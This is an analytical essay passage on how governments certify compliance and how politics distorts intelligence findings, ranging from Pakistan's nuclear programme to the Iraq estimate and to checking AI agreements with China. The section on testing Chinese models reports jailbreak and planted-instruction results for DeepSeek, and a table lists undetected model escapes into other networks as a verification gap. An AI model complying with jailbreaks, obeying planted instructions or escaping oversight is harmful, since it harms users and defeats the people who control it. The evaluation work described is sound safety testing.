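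In a speech on 13 October, Trump refused to certify, citing the condition that sanctions relief be appropriate and proportionate. Yukiya Amano, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors monitored the deal, said the same day that Iran was implementing its nuclear commitments. Senior administration officials had largely agreed. General Joseph Dunford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had told senators that his briefings indicated Iran was meeting its obligations, and Secretary of State Rex Tillerson had told reporters before the speech that the administration did not dispute Iran's technical compliance. Defence Secretary James Mattis also disagreed with the president on policy. He had testified ten days before the speech that staying in the deal was in the national interest.

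Trump had decent arguments. Some of the deal's limits would expire, and it did not cover Iran's missiles. Amano had also acknowledged in September that his agency had limited tools for checking a ban on certain weapons-related research, so finding no sign of a breach there was weaker evidence of compliance. But Trump did not need to claim a breach, because Congress had explicitly asked for his judgement about proportion.

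He blurred the point by alleging "multiple violations" in the same speech. His clearest example was that Iran had twice exceeded the 130-tonne limit on its stock of heavy water, which some reactors use, in 2016. Each time it was over by less than a tonne and then reduced the stock. Under the statute, only a material and uncured breach counted, so these episodes gave him little factual basis for refusing to certify. Anyone who heard only that the president had "decertified" Iran could easily have concluded that inspectors had caught it cheating.

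Congress let its 60 days pass without restoring sanctions. Trump withdrew from the deal in May 2018, which he could have done without any certificate.

### Israel's assurances

In February 2024 President Biden issued National Security Memorandum 20, which required the Secretary of State to obtain written assurances from countries receiving American weapons. Each country had to promise to use the weapons in line with international humanitarian law, which protects civilians in war, and not to arbitrarily block humanitarian aid backed by the United States. The Secretary then had to judge whether the assurances were "credible and reliable". Countries at war had to provide theirs within 45 days, and the administration had to report to Congress on how they had behaved.

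On 10 May 2024, the Biden administration sent Congress a report that included some strong criticism of Israel's conduct in the Gaza war, which followed Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023. The administration wrote that it was "reasonable to assess" that Israeli forces had used American weapons in instances inconsistent with humanitarian law or with best practice for protecting civilians, and that Israel had contributed significantly to the shortage of aid, particularly early in the war. Yet it accepted Israel's assurances as credible and reliable enough for arms transfers to continue, and it did not "currently" assess that Israel was restricting American aid within the meaning of the law.

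Some experts inside the government had advised otherwise. Reuters reported in April 2024 that four State Department bureaus, including those responsible for human rights and refugees, had told Secretary of State Antony Blinken in a joint submission that Israel's assurances were neither credible nor reliable. They listed eight military actions that raised serious questions about violations and eleven that they said arbitrarily restricted aid. Other bureaus disagreed or took no position, and the bureau that handles arms transfers warned that suspending weapons would limit Israel's ability to respond to threats from outside its borders. That is a serious reason to keep sending weapons, but it is irrelevant to whether Israel had kept its word.

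Brett Murphy of ProPublica reported in September 2024 that the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which ran much of the aid effort, had also sent Blinken a memo concluding that Israel was arbitrarily impeding aid. Stacy Gilbert, a State Department official who had worked on the May report, resigned that month. She said senior officials had taken the drafting away from subject experts and that the conclusion on aid was plainly untrue.

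The State Department stood by the report. One spokesman said that Blinken hears a range of views and considers them all, and another denied that the administration had twisted facts. Blinken also argued that it was very hard to reach firm conclusions about individual strikes during a war against fighters who hide among civilians. His argument is fair for humanitarian law, because investigators need to know what a commander knew and intended. It is less convincing for aid delivery, because USAID and the refugee bureau dealt with delayed trucks and refused permits every day. The department's better argument there was that access had improved by May. The report's conclusion on aid was limited to the present by the word "currently", which a reader could easily miss.

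Leaked advice is selective, and the four bureaus are only part of the department. Still, the reports establish that knowledgeable officials disagreed on a factual question and that Congress received the conclusion without their dissent. Senator Chris Van Hollen, whose proposed legislation had prompted the memorandum, complained that the administration had avoided the hard questions. The United States continued to supply weapons, and the Trump administration rescinded the memorandum in February 2025.

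### Where each certification failed

| | Pakistan, 1986–1989 | Iran, October 2017 | Israel, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Pakistan "does not possess" a nuclear device, and aid will significantly reduce the risk that it will | Iran is fully implementing the deal, with no uncured material breach or weapons advance, and relief from sanctions is proportionate and vital to security | Assurances on the laws of war and humanitarian aid are "credible and reliable" |
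| Expert finding | Enough bomb fuel by 1986; disputed reports of a weapon; an assembled warhead known during 1989 | Inspectors reported that Iran was implementing its commitments | Several bureaus and USAID found arbitrary limits on aid; other bureaus disagreed or took no position |
| Certificate | Signed every year until the refusal of 1990 | Refused, on the ground of proportion | Assurances accepted, with criticism |
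| Link that gave way | The compliance judgement, which depended on an unstated meaning of "possess" | The public statement, which mixed a policy objection with charges of cheating | The compliance judgement, which went against specialist advice that Congress did not see |

A lack of expertise did not cause the main problem in any of the three cases. More inspectors in Iran would not have changed Trump's view of the deal, and better satellite images of Kahuta would not have helped Reagan's lawyers decide what "possess" meant.

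### Keep fact and policy in separate clauses

The Iran law separated facts from policy better than the Pressler amendment did. Congress had listed its conditions one by one, so anyone could check which ones Trump relied on when he refused to certify, and compare the rest with the inspectors' reports. But a single certificate covered all the conditions, so when Trump refused to certify over one policy objection, his refusal sounded like a finding against Iran.

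A better law would require an official to report what the other party had done, regardless of what the president wanted to do about it, and require the president to explain in a separate document whether to continue the aid or the deal, and why. In the invented case of Larkfield, a department would first report the two stray name lookups and the 30 unlogged runs, then explain separately why it was keeping the contract. The "credible and reliable" test in Biden's memorandum combined these two questions. Accepting an assurance allowed weapons transfers to continue, so an official who doubted the assurance but wanted to keep arming Israel had no accurate option.

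Separate clauses won't help much if the factual one is vague. Congress could have specified whether possession included an unassembled bomb, and either answer would have been better than silence. It could also have set a standard of proof, which would have avoided the quarrel between Solarz and the State Department's lawyers over whether Reagan could wait for a jury.

The best argument against this approach is that a public finding can itself cause harm. American officials in the 1980s worried that India might attack Pakistan's nuclear plants, and a presidential announcement that Pakistan had a bomb might have made an attack more likely. That is a good reason to send some findings to Congress in secret, but it doesn't justify a public certificate that leaves people believing the opposite.

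### Provide an open waiver

Reagan's two statements of 1987 and 1988 are the best evidence for giving officials a waiver. When he had a waiver, he used it and told Congress roughly what the problem was, but without one he signed a certificate that mentioned no problem.

Critics can reply that a waiver makes the condition ineffective. During the Pervez affair, Representative James Leach said that the Solarz amendment put the administration in such a difficult position that a national security waiver was "virtually inevitable". The Pressler amendment had no waiver, and in 1990 it stopped the F-16s, which a waiver might well have let through. But for the previous five years it had produced certificates instead of pressure. By the time it stopped the jets, the Afghan war mattered less and Pakistan had its warhead.

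A waiver can also go unused. A separate law, section 620I of the Foreign Assistance Act, bars security aid to countries that restrict American humanitarian aid, but lets the president continue it for national security reasons. Biden could have accepted the specialists' view of Israel's conduct and invoked that power. He would then have had to tell the public that an ally was blocking food and medicine and that he was arming it anyway. An official who badly wants to avoid saying so will still find it easier to interpret the facts generously.

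Congress can at least make waivers informative and temporary. The Symington waiver of January 1988 had an expiry date and came with written reasons, so members knew what they would have to reconsider in 1990 and on what grounds. Waivers can also be useful in bargaining. In July 1987 Adelman wanted Reagan to invoke the Solarz amendment and offer to waive it only if Pakistan stopped its smuggling and accepted a verifiable halt to enrichment above 5%. After India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, the Congressional Research Service's *India-Pakistan Nuclear Tests and U.S. Response* listed a similar option, in which Congress would let the president waive sanctions in return for specific acts of restraint. Adelman's plan might have failed, since Zia had already broken one promise about enrichment, but it would have required Reagan to say openly that Pakistan had broken the rules before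 offering a waiver.

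## How has arms control divided the work between intelligence analysts and policy officials?

Arms control has long separated finding facts from judging them, unlike the certificates on Pakistan. When the United States agrees with another country to limit weapons, American intelligence agencies watch what that country does, and policy officials decide whether it has broken the agreement. Specialists call the first job monitoring and the second verification, or judging compliance.

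Suppose a treaty bans missiles with a range above 500 kilometres, and analysts track a new missile that flies 480. They can estimate how much fuel it had left and conclude that it could probably have flown 600. To determine whether the missile is banned, lawyers have to decide whether the treaty limits how far a missile has flown or how far it could fly. Policy officials then decide whether to allege a violation.

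### The law behind the annual report

By 15 April each year, the president must send Congress a report on whether other countries are keeping their arms control agreements. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, the Secretary of State prepares it with the concurrence of the intelligence chief, now the Director of National Intelligence, and in consultation with the Secretaries of Defense and Energy and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Secretary of State can disregard the advice of the officials he consults, but he needs the intelligence chief's agreement. Until Congress rewrote the law in 1998, the intelligence chief only had to be consulted. The FRONTIER Act would likewise require only consultation with its Under Secretary for AI Security before an emergency suspension.

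The law also requires the report's sections on other countries to summarise in detail the information, analysis and conclusions that the intelligence agencies supplied, at least in classified annexes. Since 2015, the Director of National Intelligence has had to send Congress a separate assessment by 15 June if the president misses the April deadline. This requirement does not apply when the report arrives on time but leaves out the important parts.

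Congress also gave the director of national intelligence part of the compliance judgement for one treaty, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. A 2017 law required the director to notify congressional committees within 15 days of determining that a new Russian system was inconsistent with the treaty.

In its *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), the State Department says it provides the policy advice and legal expertise and relies on the intelligence agencies for the facts. It calls conduct a "violation" only when the government has determined that a country broke a binding obligation. If the government has reason to suspect a breach but the facts or the law remain uncertain, the department reports a "compliance concern". It uses the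 term "adherence" rather than "compliance" for promises that are not legally binding.

These terms give officials a middle option when they are uncertain, which the president did not have when certifying Pakistan in 1987. The department found North Korea in violation of the treaty against biological weapons, but wrote that it lacked the information to determine whether China had eliminated its old weapons programme, as the treaty requires. On Burma, it wrote that the evidence did not support a conclusion that the country had violated the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2024, though its lack of openness about past work remained a concern.

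The same split appears before the Senate approves a treaty. Intelligence analysts estimate how well they could monitor each limit, and the State Department assesses whether the treaty is verifiable. The reference entry *Assistant Secretary of State for Arms Control, Verification, and Compliance* lists verifiability assessments among that official's duties, along with special compliance reports that the Senate has required as a condition of approving particular treaties.

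The two documents can differ in their conclusions without contradicting each other. Paul Nitze, an adviser to President Reagan, told senators in 1988 that a treaty was effectively verifiable if the United States would detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond. By this standard, analysts might report that they would probably miss ten hidden missiles, and officials might still call the treaty verifiable because ten missiles would not change the military balance. The officials' judgement depends on what ten missiles could do, which is partly a question for the armed forces.

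### One magnitude, two yields

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in 1974. It limits underground nuclear weapon tests to a yield of 150 kilotons, equivalent to 150,000 tonnes of TNT. Neither country ratified it until 1990, but both said they would respect the limit in the meantime. Because American scientists could not visit Soviet tests, they estimated the yields from seismic recordings.

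An underground explosion sends compression waves through the Earth, and seismologists work out a body-wave magnitude, *m*, from their strength at distant stations. The magnitude rises with the logarithm of the yield *Y* in kilotons:

*m* = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *Y*

Seismologists have to find *a* and *b* by recording explosions whose yields they know, and for American seismologists those were mostly tests in Nevada. John Murphy's 1981 study of American tests gives *a* = 3.92 and *b* = 0.81 for water-saturated rock in Nevada. Ringdal, Marshall and Alewine later published a formula with *a* = 4.45 and *b* = 0.75 for Shagan River, the Soviet site in eastern Kazakhstan where the largest tests took place.

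A nuclear test in eastern Kazakhstan appears larger in distant seismic readings than one of the same size in Nevada, mostly because of the rock far below the test sites. The upper mantle under Nevada is hot and absorbs much of the seismic waves' energy, while the colder mantle under eastern Kazakhstan lets more of it through.

Solving the formula for yield gives log₁₀ *Y* = (*m* − *a*)/*b*. For a Soviet test of magnitude 6.1, the Nevada constants give (6.1 − 3.92)/0.81 = 2.69, or about 490 kilotons, more than three times the limit. The Shagan River constants give (6.1 − 4.45)/0.75 = 2.2, or about 158 kilotons.

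| Magnitude | Yield with the Nevada constants | Yield with the Shagan River constants |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7 | 158 kilotons | 46 kilotons |
| 6.0 | 370 kilotons | 117 kilotons |
| 6.1 | 490 kilotons | 158 kilotons |

Because the scale is logarithmic, an error of only 0.1 in the magnitude changes the estimated yield by about a third.

Even with the right constants, the yield of a test of exactly 150 kilotons would be overestimated about half the time. If 95% of estimates fall within a factor of two of the true yield, about one such test in forty would appear to exceed 300 kilotons. The negotiators also knew that a bomb's designers can't predict its yield exactly. As van der Vink and Paine explain, the two sides allowed for one or two slight, unintended breaches a year, under what became known as the "whoops" clause. So an estimate of 158 kilotons did not establish a violation.

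### The charge and the estimate move apart

In 1977 the Carter administration began correcting its estimates of Soviet test yields for differences in geology. *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, published by the conservative Heritage Foundation, presents this as a way of avoiding a confrontation with Moscow. Tests that had looked like 300 kilotons now counted as within the treaty limit, and within a year, according to the foundation, the Soviets were again testing at what looked like twice that limit.

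The suspicion was reasonable, because an administration that wanted arms control had changed a technical constant, and the change made an awkward violation disappear. People outside the government could not easily tell whether the change was politically motivated. But the correction could be right despite being convenient, since the physical reason for it did not depend on who was president.

In January 1984, the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the limit, but admitted that the evidence was ambiguous. Seismologists advising the Defense Department then recommended a larger correction for geology, which would lower estimates of the tests' size. In early 1986, the CIA changed its method, which lowered its estimates of large Soviet tests by roughly a fifth, according to press reports at the time. The administration still repeated the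 charge to Congress in 1987.

In August 1987, Evernden and Marsh argued in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* that failing to account for differences between the test sites had led to overestimates of Soviet yields and incorrect claims of cheating. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress on science, treated the size of the explosions as a technical question and Soviet compliance as part of a political debate that the technical answers could inform. It concluded in 1988 that the pattern of estimated yields was consistent with a country observing the 150-kiloton limit.

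The administration could fairly reply that evidence consistent with the limit did not prove compliance, since a few tests might have exceeded it. It also wanted measurements at the test sites, and the uncertainty was a good argument for them. But officials who wanted better verification had a reason to keep describing the existing evidence as troubling, and they did so after their own experts had become less concerned.

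In August and September 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured two nuclear explosions, one in Nevada and one at the Soviet test site at Shagan River, each with an agreed yield between 100 and 150 kilotons. The Americans put a cable in a hole near the Soviet bomb and timed how quickly the shock wave crushed it, which gives the yield without relying on distant seismometers. Seismic stations recorded the Soviet explosion at a magnitude of about 6.0. Converting that magnitude to a yield with the constants for Nevada gives 370 kilotons, far above the range that both sides had agreed and that the cable measurements supported.

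The joint experiment showed that the Nevada calibration badly exaggerated Soviet yields and that the seismologists' correction was about right, though it didn't prove that every earlier Soviet test had been legal. The governments then agreed in a 1990 protocol on how to measure each other's large tests, and the treaty entered into force that year.

Analysts had moved steadily towards the right answer, but the division of labour did not make policy officials follow them. The phrase "likely violation" let officials combine a physical estimate, an allowance for error and a view of Soviet motives. If the president had published the constants behind the physical estimate along with the accusation, seismologists could have said exactly where they disagreed.

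### The disputed report of 2019

The public version of the State Department's annual compliance report shrank from 45 pages to 12 in 2019. The department posted it on 16 April, removed it, and restored it the next day without explanation. *Dispute Flares Among U.S. Officials Over Iran Arms Control Report* (Landay and Mohammed, 2019) cited five sources who said that intelligence agencies and some State Department officials thought the report slanted the assessments of Iran.

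The short version omitted Russia's conduct under the INF Treaty and replaced the usual detailed assessments of several countries with five paragraphs of "country concerns". It also left out the judgement of American intelligence and the international nuclear inspectors at the IAEA that Iran had ended its weapons programme in 2003 and was complying with the 2015 nuclear deal. The department argued that Iran's archive of old nuclear documents, disclosed by Israel in 2018, raised questions about whether Iran planned to resume the programme. It gave no evidence that Iran had resumed it.

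Three of the sources described a disagreement between Yleem Poblete, the assistant secretary whose bureau drafted the report, and her superior, Andrea Thompson. Two said Poblete had wanted to include news stories and opinion pieces. A former official said an early draft of the unclassified version contained classified information. If so, the department had a legitimate reason to cut that information, but not the intelligence agencies' main conclusion on Iran.

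The State Department told the reporters that it had reached its judgement on Iran after carefully assessing all relevant information. It said it had published the short version to meet the 15 April deadline and would issue a longer one after reviewing what it could declassify. Because the department met the deadline, the Director of National Intelligence did not have to send Congress a separate assessment in June, though nobody seems to have shown that this was the purpose.

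The three Democrats who chaired the House committees on intelligence, foreign affairs and armed services had seen the classified annex. In a letter published as *Schiff, Engel, and Smith Demand Briefing and Documents on Arms Control* (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, 2019), they wrote that it contained dozens of paragraphs already marked as unclassified, many of them similar to passages made public in earlier reports. They had a political interest in embarrassing the administration, but anyone with a clearance could check this claim without taking a view on Iran. The claim is hard to reconcile with the department's explanation, because paragraphs already marked unclassified should not have needed a long declassification review.

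A former official who had worked in Poblete's bureau objected instead, in Just Security's *Cooking the WMD Books*, that the April text dwelt on what Iran might do, although the law asks the department to assess what countries have done. By the April text's standard, the former official argued, some American allies with advanced nuclear industries would also raise "serious concerns".

Poblete resigned in June. Breaking Defense's *Poblete's Resignation Weakens State's Security Bench* (2019) reported a rumour that Thompson had forced her out because she believed Poblete had "fiddled with the facts" on Iran.

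Poblete (2025) has since made almost the opposite accusation in *Arms Control, International Security, and U.S. Assistance to Europe*, her testimony to a House subcommittee. She said officials had hidden intelligence and the views of individual agencies from her despite her clearances, "particularly in the Compliance Report". She said the State Department's intelligence bureau and some other agencies had acted as policymakers and supplied biased information. She also accused intelligence officials of giving her the findings of international organisations instead of American intelligence, and colleagues of changing approved language before it reached the Secretary.

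Some reporting from 2019 supports part of her story. According to Iran Watch's summary of *Sources say Pompeo Aides 'Softened' Iran Report Despite Signals Intelligence* (Rosen, 2019), an earlier draft had described intercepted communications about Iranian attempts to buy items for developing nuclear weapons and nuclear submarines. The department moved the drafting to another bureau after the April dispute, and the version published in August omitted that detail.

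Both accusations could be partly true. Analysts may leave out an intercept because they think it is weak or because publishing it would expose how they got it. A policy official who believes that Iran is cheating can see this as concealment and may then look for evidence elsewhere, perhaps in newspapers. To the analysts, that looks like an attempt to bypass them. Nobody has published enough of the intelligence to settle who was right about the intercepts.

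Outsiders can at least compare the two versions. In August, the department's full *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2019) reported the intelligence agencies' assessment that Iran was not engaged in the key activities needed to design and develop a nuclear weapon. In the next paragraph, which began "Notwithstanding these assessments", the department argued that Iran had kept its old files and scientists to help with any future decision to build one.

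The August version is a decent example of how the division of labour should work. It clearly separates the finding from the inference, so a reader can accept the finding while doubting the inference. The April version contained only the inference. The legal requirement of concurrence gives limited protection against this kind of omission, because an intelligence chief can agree with everything in a report even if it leaves out the most important point.

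### Testing Chinese models from outside

An official certifying an AI developer in China would depend on intelligence much more than one certifying Anthropic or OpenAI. The US government can ask an American developer for logs and threaten its business, but it can't put American evaluators in the offices of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, unless the Chinese government agrees.

Chinese developers often publish their models' weights, so American testers can run the models on their own computers without asking anyone. CAISI did this for its evaluation of DeepSeek's models, published in September 2025. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. As an agent, it was on average 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert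 it. CAISI also found that the best American models performed better, especially in software engineering and cybersecurity. It later found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release but still behind the leading American ones.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the DeepSeek results showed why relying on foreign AI was dangerous and shortsighted. The testers had compared only three models from one Chinese company with a few American ones. Foreign AI includes French and Canadian models, which they did not test, and whether relying on it is shortsighted also depends on price, alternatives and the kind of use. Lutnick's statement went beyond the finding, much as the invented department's sentence about Larkfield did.

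Eric Hartford, who develops open-weight models, accused the government of turning open science into a security scare. He stressed that CAISI had not reported finding any backdoor or spyware in the weights, and argued that people who run a model on their own computers don't send their data to China. These are fair points about espionage, but they don't address the jailbreaking results, which matter to anyone who builds a product on the model. CAISI's comparison was also uneven, because the company hosting a closed model can add filters around it, while downloaded weights come without them. The difference in safety is real, but it partly reflects how the companies distribute their models rather than how carefully they trained them.

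These evaluations could not show whether DeepSeek had kept a promise, because the company had made none to the United States and CAISI tested finished models, not the training that produced them.

### What could an outsider observe?

Researchers have started to work out how countries could check agreements on AI. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) covers three groups of methods: those a country could use without permission, such as satellite images, energy monitoring, customs records and whistleblowers; inspections of data centres, chip factories and developers; and methods that rely on features built into the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, proposes six largely independent layers of verification, based on security features in the chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them,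 and people such as whistleblowers. They warn that many of the technologies don't exist yet or haven't been thoroughly tested against attack.

Suppose the United States and China each agreed not to train a model with more than 10^26 operations without telling the other. An Nvidia H100, an AI chip released in 2022, can sustain roughly 4 × 10^14 operations a second during training. A run of that size would need 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 32,000 chips for 90 days. At 1.4 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the cooling and other equipment, they would use about 45 megawatts.

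A satellite could probably find a building of that size, and analysts could estimate its power use from the cooling equipment and electricity lines. They could then conclude that it was big enough to break the agreement in three months, but not that it had been used to do so, because the same chips might have been used during those months to answer customers' questions.

The calculation also uses American constants, much as the early estimates of Soviet tests did. An American analyst will overestimate a Chinese company's training run if its chips do fewer operations per watt than American chips, and underestimate it if its engineers keep the chips busier. Even an accurate estimate could mislead an official who cares about the danger, because a company with better training methods might build a more dangerous model with less computation.

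The table sets out how far outsiders could get with several possible commitments.

| Commitment | What outsiders could observe | What would need access or cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Build no data centre above a certain size | Construction, cooling equipment, power lines, some chip purchases | The number and type of chips inside |
| Train no model above a certain amount of computation without notice | A rough upper limit for each known site | What the chips computed, and runs spread over several sites |
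| Test each model before release | The abilities of the released model, especially if the weights are public | Whether the tests took place, and what the company did with the results |
| Keep models out of other people's networks | Intrusions that victims notice | Whether a model acted on its own, and escapes that nobody noticed |
| Protect model weights from theft | Stolen copies that turn up elsewhere | The company's actual security |
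| Warn the other country about serious incidents | Warnings that arrive | Incidents that the other country kept quiet |

Intelligence could fill some of the gaps in the right-hand column. An intercepted message or a well-placed source might reveal a hidden training run. But an official could rarely publish that evidence, and the developer could easily deny it. Inspectors would also have a harder job than those who counted missiles, because a company can copy a model in minutes and delete it before they arrive.

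Jay Clayton's two posts would blur the American division of work between intelligence analysts and policy officials. If a law like the one for arms control required the president to report on a Chinese AI company's conduct, Clayton might have to concur, as intelligence chief, in a report on a policy he had helped shape as chair of the Super Intelligence Force.

### The dialogue with China

No such agreement exists for AI, so there is no compliance to certify. In May 2026, President Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a "protocol", particularly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to AFP's report in TAG24, *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. By September, American and Chinese teams were discussing AI alongside trade. China Daily's *Chinese,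 US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive".

In November, Bessent described a direct channel for the United States and China to warn each other promptly about serious AI incidents. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that he also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Sputnik is Russian state media, but it was quoting a public speech. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

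Without a threshold, nobody can judge whether a country has used the channel as it promised. If a Chinese company's model got into an American hospital's network and Beijing sent no warning, Chinese officials could say they had not considered the incident serious. Because the promise is probably not legally binding, American officials would have at most what the State Department calls an adherence concern, and it would be weak because nobody has said what adherence requires.

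Mistrust between the United States and China over AI is considerable. American officials have accused Chinese companies of copying American models by training on their outputs, and Beijing has accused Washington of trying to hold Chinese AI down. Unofficial talks have gone better, according to KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026). Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who took part in some of them, says years of quiet discussion made possible the 2024 agreement that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side can check from outside whether the other is keeping that agreement.

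Unofficial contacts also helped to monitor nuclear tests. In 1986, two years before the governments measured each other's explosions, an American environmental group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences set up seismic stations near the Soviet test site. Testers in both countries could take a similar first step for AI by separately evaluating the same published model and comparing their scores. Neither side would have to reveal a secret, and both would learn how much of a disagreement about a model comes from the way they test it.

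## How does political pressure distort a certification, and how much can it still tell us?

The American division of labour on arms control protects a finding only if policy officials do not interfere with the analysts. *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization* (Rovner, 2008) studies cases in which officials did interfere, from the Vietnam War to the invasion of Iraq. Officials may politicize intelligence directly, by pressing for a particular conclusion or appointing people who will supply it, or indirectly, by signalling which conclusions they would welcome.

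A president can lawfully ignore his analysts, but Rovner argues that leaders sometimes pressure them anyway because they have to win support for their decisions, and secret intelligence is unusually persuasive. He expects politicization when a leader has publicly committed to a controversial policy and some group at home could wreck it. In 1964 President Johnson had made no firm commitment in Vietnam and faced little opposition, so his administration ignored estimates that undercut the case for intervention. By 1967 he had a strategy to defend and an antiwar movement to contend with, and the White House forced the CIA to accept the military's lower count of enemy forces.

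Certification tends to create both of Rovner's conditions at once. The official makes a public commitment, often because a legislature that could cut off funding has demanded one. If Rovner is right, a certification requirement may itself put pressure on the experts whose work it was supposed to bring in.

Rovner notes that Richard Betts, another political scientist, puts more weight on the analysts, who can slant their conclusions unconsciously because of their own views.

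Keeping experts away from officials might reduce the pressure, but analysis also fails if officials can't use it. According to a review in The American Interest (2007), a core idea of Betts's book *Enemies of Intelligence* is that intelligence agencies exist to give useful insight to the officials who make decisions. Suppose the evaluators of Larkfield, the invented developer, reported only that they saw no outside connections in 370 logged runs, and refused to discuss what the two stray name lookups might mean. This would protect them from accusations of bias, but the official would have to interpret the lookups without their help.

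Betts (2025) argues in *The Intelligence Community's Politicization* that the main value of analysis often lies in telling leaders what they don't want to hear. Distance from leaders may not protect analysts much from political pressure. President Nixon distrusted the CIA and kept it at a distance, yet his administration still pressed for a more alarming estimate of a Soviet missile. On that evidence, separating Jay Clayton's two posts would help less than one might hope.

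### Six routes of distortion

Officials can influence a finding by *choosing the experts*. In 1976 President Ford, under pressure from the right of his party, let a group of outside hardliners called Team B challenge the agencies' estimate of Soviet forces. Betts reports that in 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, dismissed the top managers of the National Intelligence Council after it produced an assessment that undercut the legal basis for deporting Venezuelan migrants. She also moved the council into her headquarters, which her spokesperson described as a way to end politicization. New leaders are entitled to choose their staff, but the council's remaining analysts almost certainly noticed that the dismissals followed the assessment.

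Officials can distort a certification by *narrowing the question*, without replacing the experts. In 1967 the CIA and the military disagreed about whom to count as an enemy fighter, and Rovner thinks both had plausible rules. By insisting on the military's total, the White House made its strategy look workable without disproving anything the CIA had observed.

*Changing the standard of proof* can reverse a conclusion drawn from the same evidence. Larkfield's 30 unlogged runs, for instance, count against the company only if it bears the burden of proof. The department can defensibly place the burden on either side, provided it decides before it knows which conclusion will result.

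*Editing out doubt* happens later, and politicians don't have to do it themselves. About 50 analysts at US Central Command complained in 2015 that senior officials had changed their assessments of the Islamic State. War on the Rocks noted that the pressure seemed to come from the command's own intelligence managers.

*Delaying the report* can make even an accurate finding useless. In July 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee published its criticism of the intelligence agencies' work on Iraq but put off examining how the Bush administration had used that work. The second report came out in June 2008, after Bush had won re-election and served most of his second term.

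*Self-censorship* requires no further action by the official once people understand that their careers depend on favorable reports. George Allen, an intelligence officer during the Vietnam War, recalled that military analysts had to produce "Headway Reports", which contained only signs of progress.

Outsiders can often find evidence of a dismissal or a deleted sentence, but they have a much harder time finding a question nobody asked or a doubt an analyst never wrote down.

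### How the doubts about Iraq disappeared

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies completed a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of joint assessment, on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. They concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The CIA released a public version a week before Congress was due to vote on the use of force.

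The WMD Commission, a bipartisan panel that President Bush appointed in 2004, concluded that the assessments of Iraq's weapons were "all wrong". Patricia Wald, a former federal judge who served on the panel, writes in *Analysts and Policymakers* (2006) that the analysts had in effect reversed the burden of proof by wanting positive evidence that Saddam Hussein did *not* have the weapons. They had some excuse, since he had used chemical weapons before and had misled inspectors. But nobody seriously considered that he might have destroyed his stocks and wanted his neighbours to think he still had them.

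The nuclear judgement relied heavily on aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. Most agencies, led by the CIA, thought Iraq wanted them for centrifuges to enrich uranium. The Energy Department thought they were more likely meant for rockets, and noted in 2001 that their dimensions precisely matched those of an Iraqi rocket, according to the WMD Commission. Yet the department joined the majority in concluding that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme.

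Officially, the department based that conclusion on evidence other than the tubes. But participants told the commission that it "didn't want to come out before the war" and say the opposite, Wald reports. Both explanations may be true. An expert who censors himself can usually find a respectable reason for agreeing, so he can easily leave out the political one.

The public version then lost many of the doubts that had survived. Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004) compares the texts.

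| Classified estimate | Public version |
|---|---|
| "We judge" that Iraq has continued its weapons programmes | Iraq has continued them |
| "We judge" that Iraq has some biological agents | Iraq has them, and could potentially use them against the US homeland |
| The Energy Department, Air Force and State Department dissent on particular points | "Most analysts" hold the majority view |
| "Low confidence" about when Saddam would use the weapons | Nothing |
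| Saddam would probably attack the United States if he feared that an attack threatened his regime | Nothing |

By Wald's count, 15 of the 40 caveats in the original were missing entirely. The omission in the last row of the table may be the most important, because members of Congress were deciding whether to attack Saddam, and his expected response bore directly on that decision.

The editing did not always make the threat sound worse. Carnegie points out that the public version also omitted a claim that Iraq had probably developed genetically engineered biological weapons. Carnegie also slightly overstates how much doubt was removed from one sentence. It quotes the public claim that Iraq had "begun renewed production of chemical warfare agents" as unequivocal, but the longer version in the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document* continues "probably including" and names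 the agents. Even so, the public version stated as fact that production had restarted, while the analysts had only assessed it.

Officials had also begun the public paper before the estimate that it supposedly summarised. The National Security Archive found a draft from July 2002, two months before Congress asked for the estimate. The Archive concludes that the publicity campaign came first and the analysis then conformed to it. The draft is better evidence that the campaign came first than that the analysis conformed to it, because the agencies had been writing about Iraqi weapons for years and could have drafted the paper from that work.

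### Did officials pressure the analysts?

*Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr, 2004) recounts the Senate committee's 2004 finding that the main judgements "either overstated, or were not supported by" the underlying reporting. The committee's members disagreed about why. Republicans stressed that no analyst had reported pressure, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Question of Pressure Splits Panel*. Senator Jay Rockefeller, the leading Democrat, objected that analysts had worked under "intense pressure" after senior officials had already announced their conclusions.

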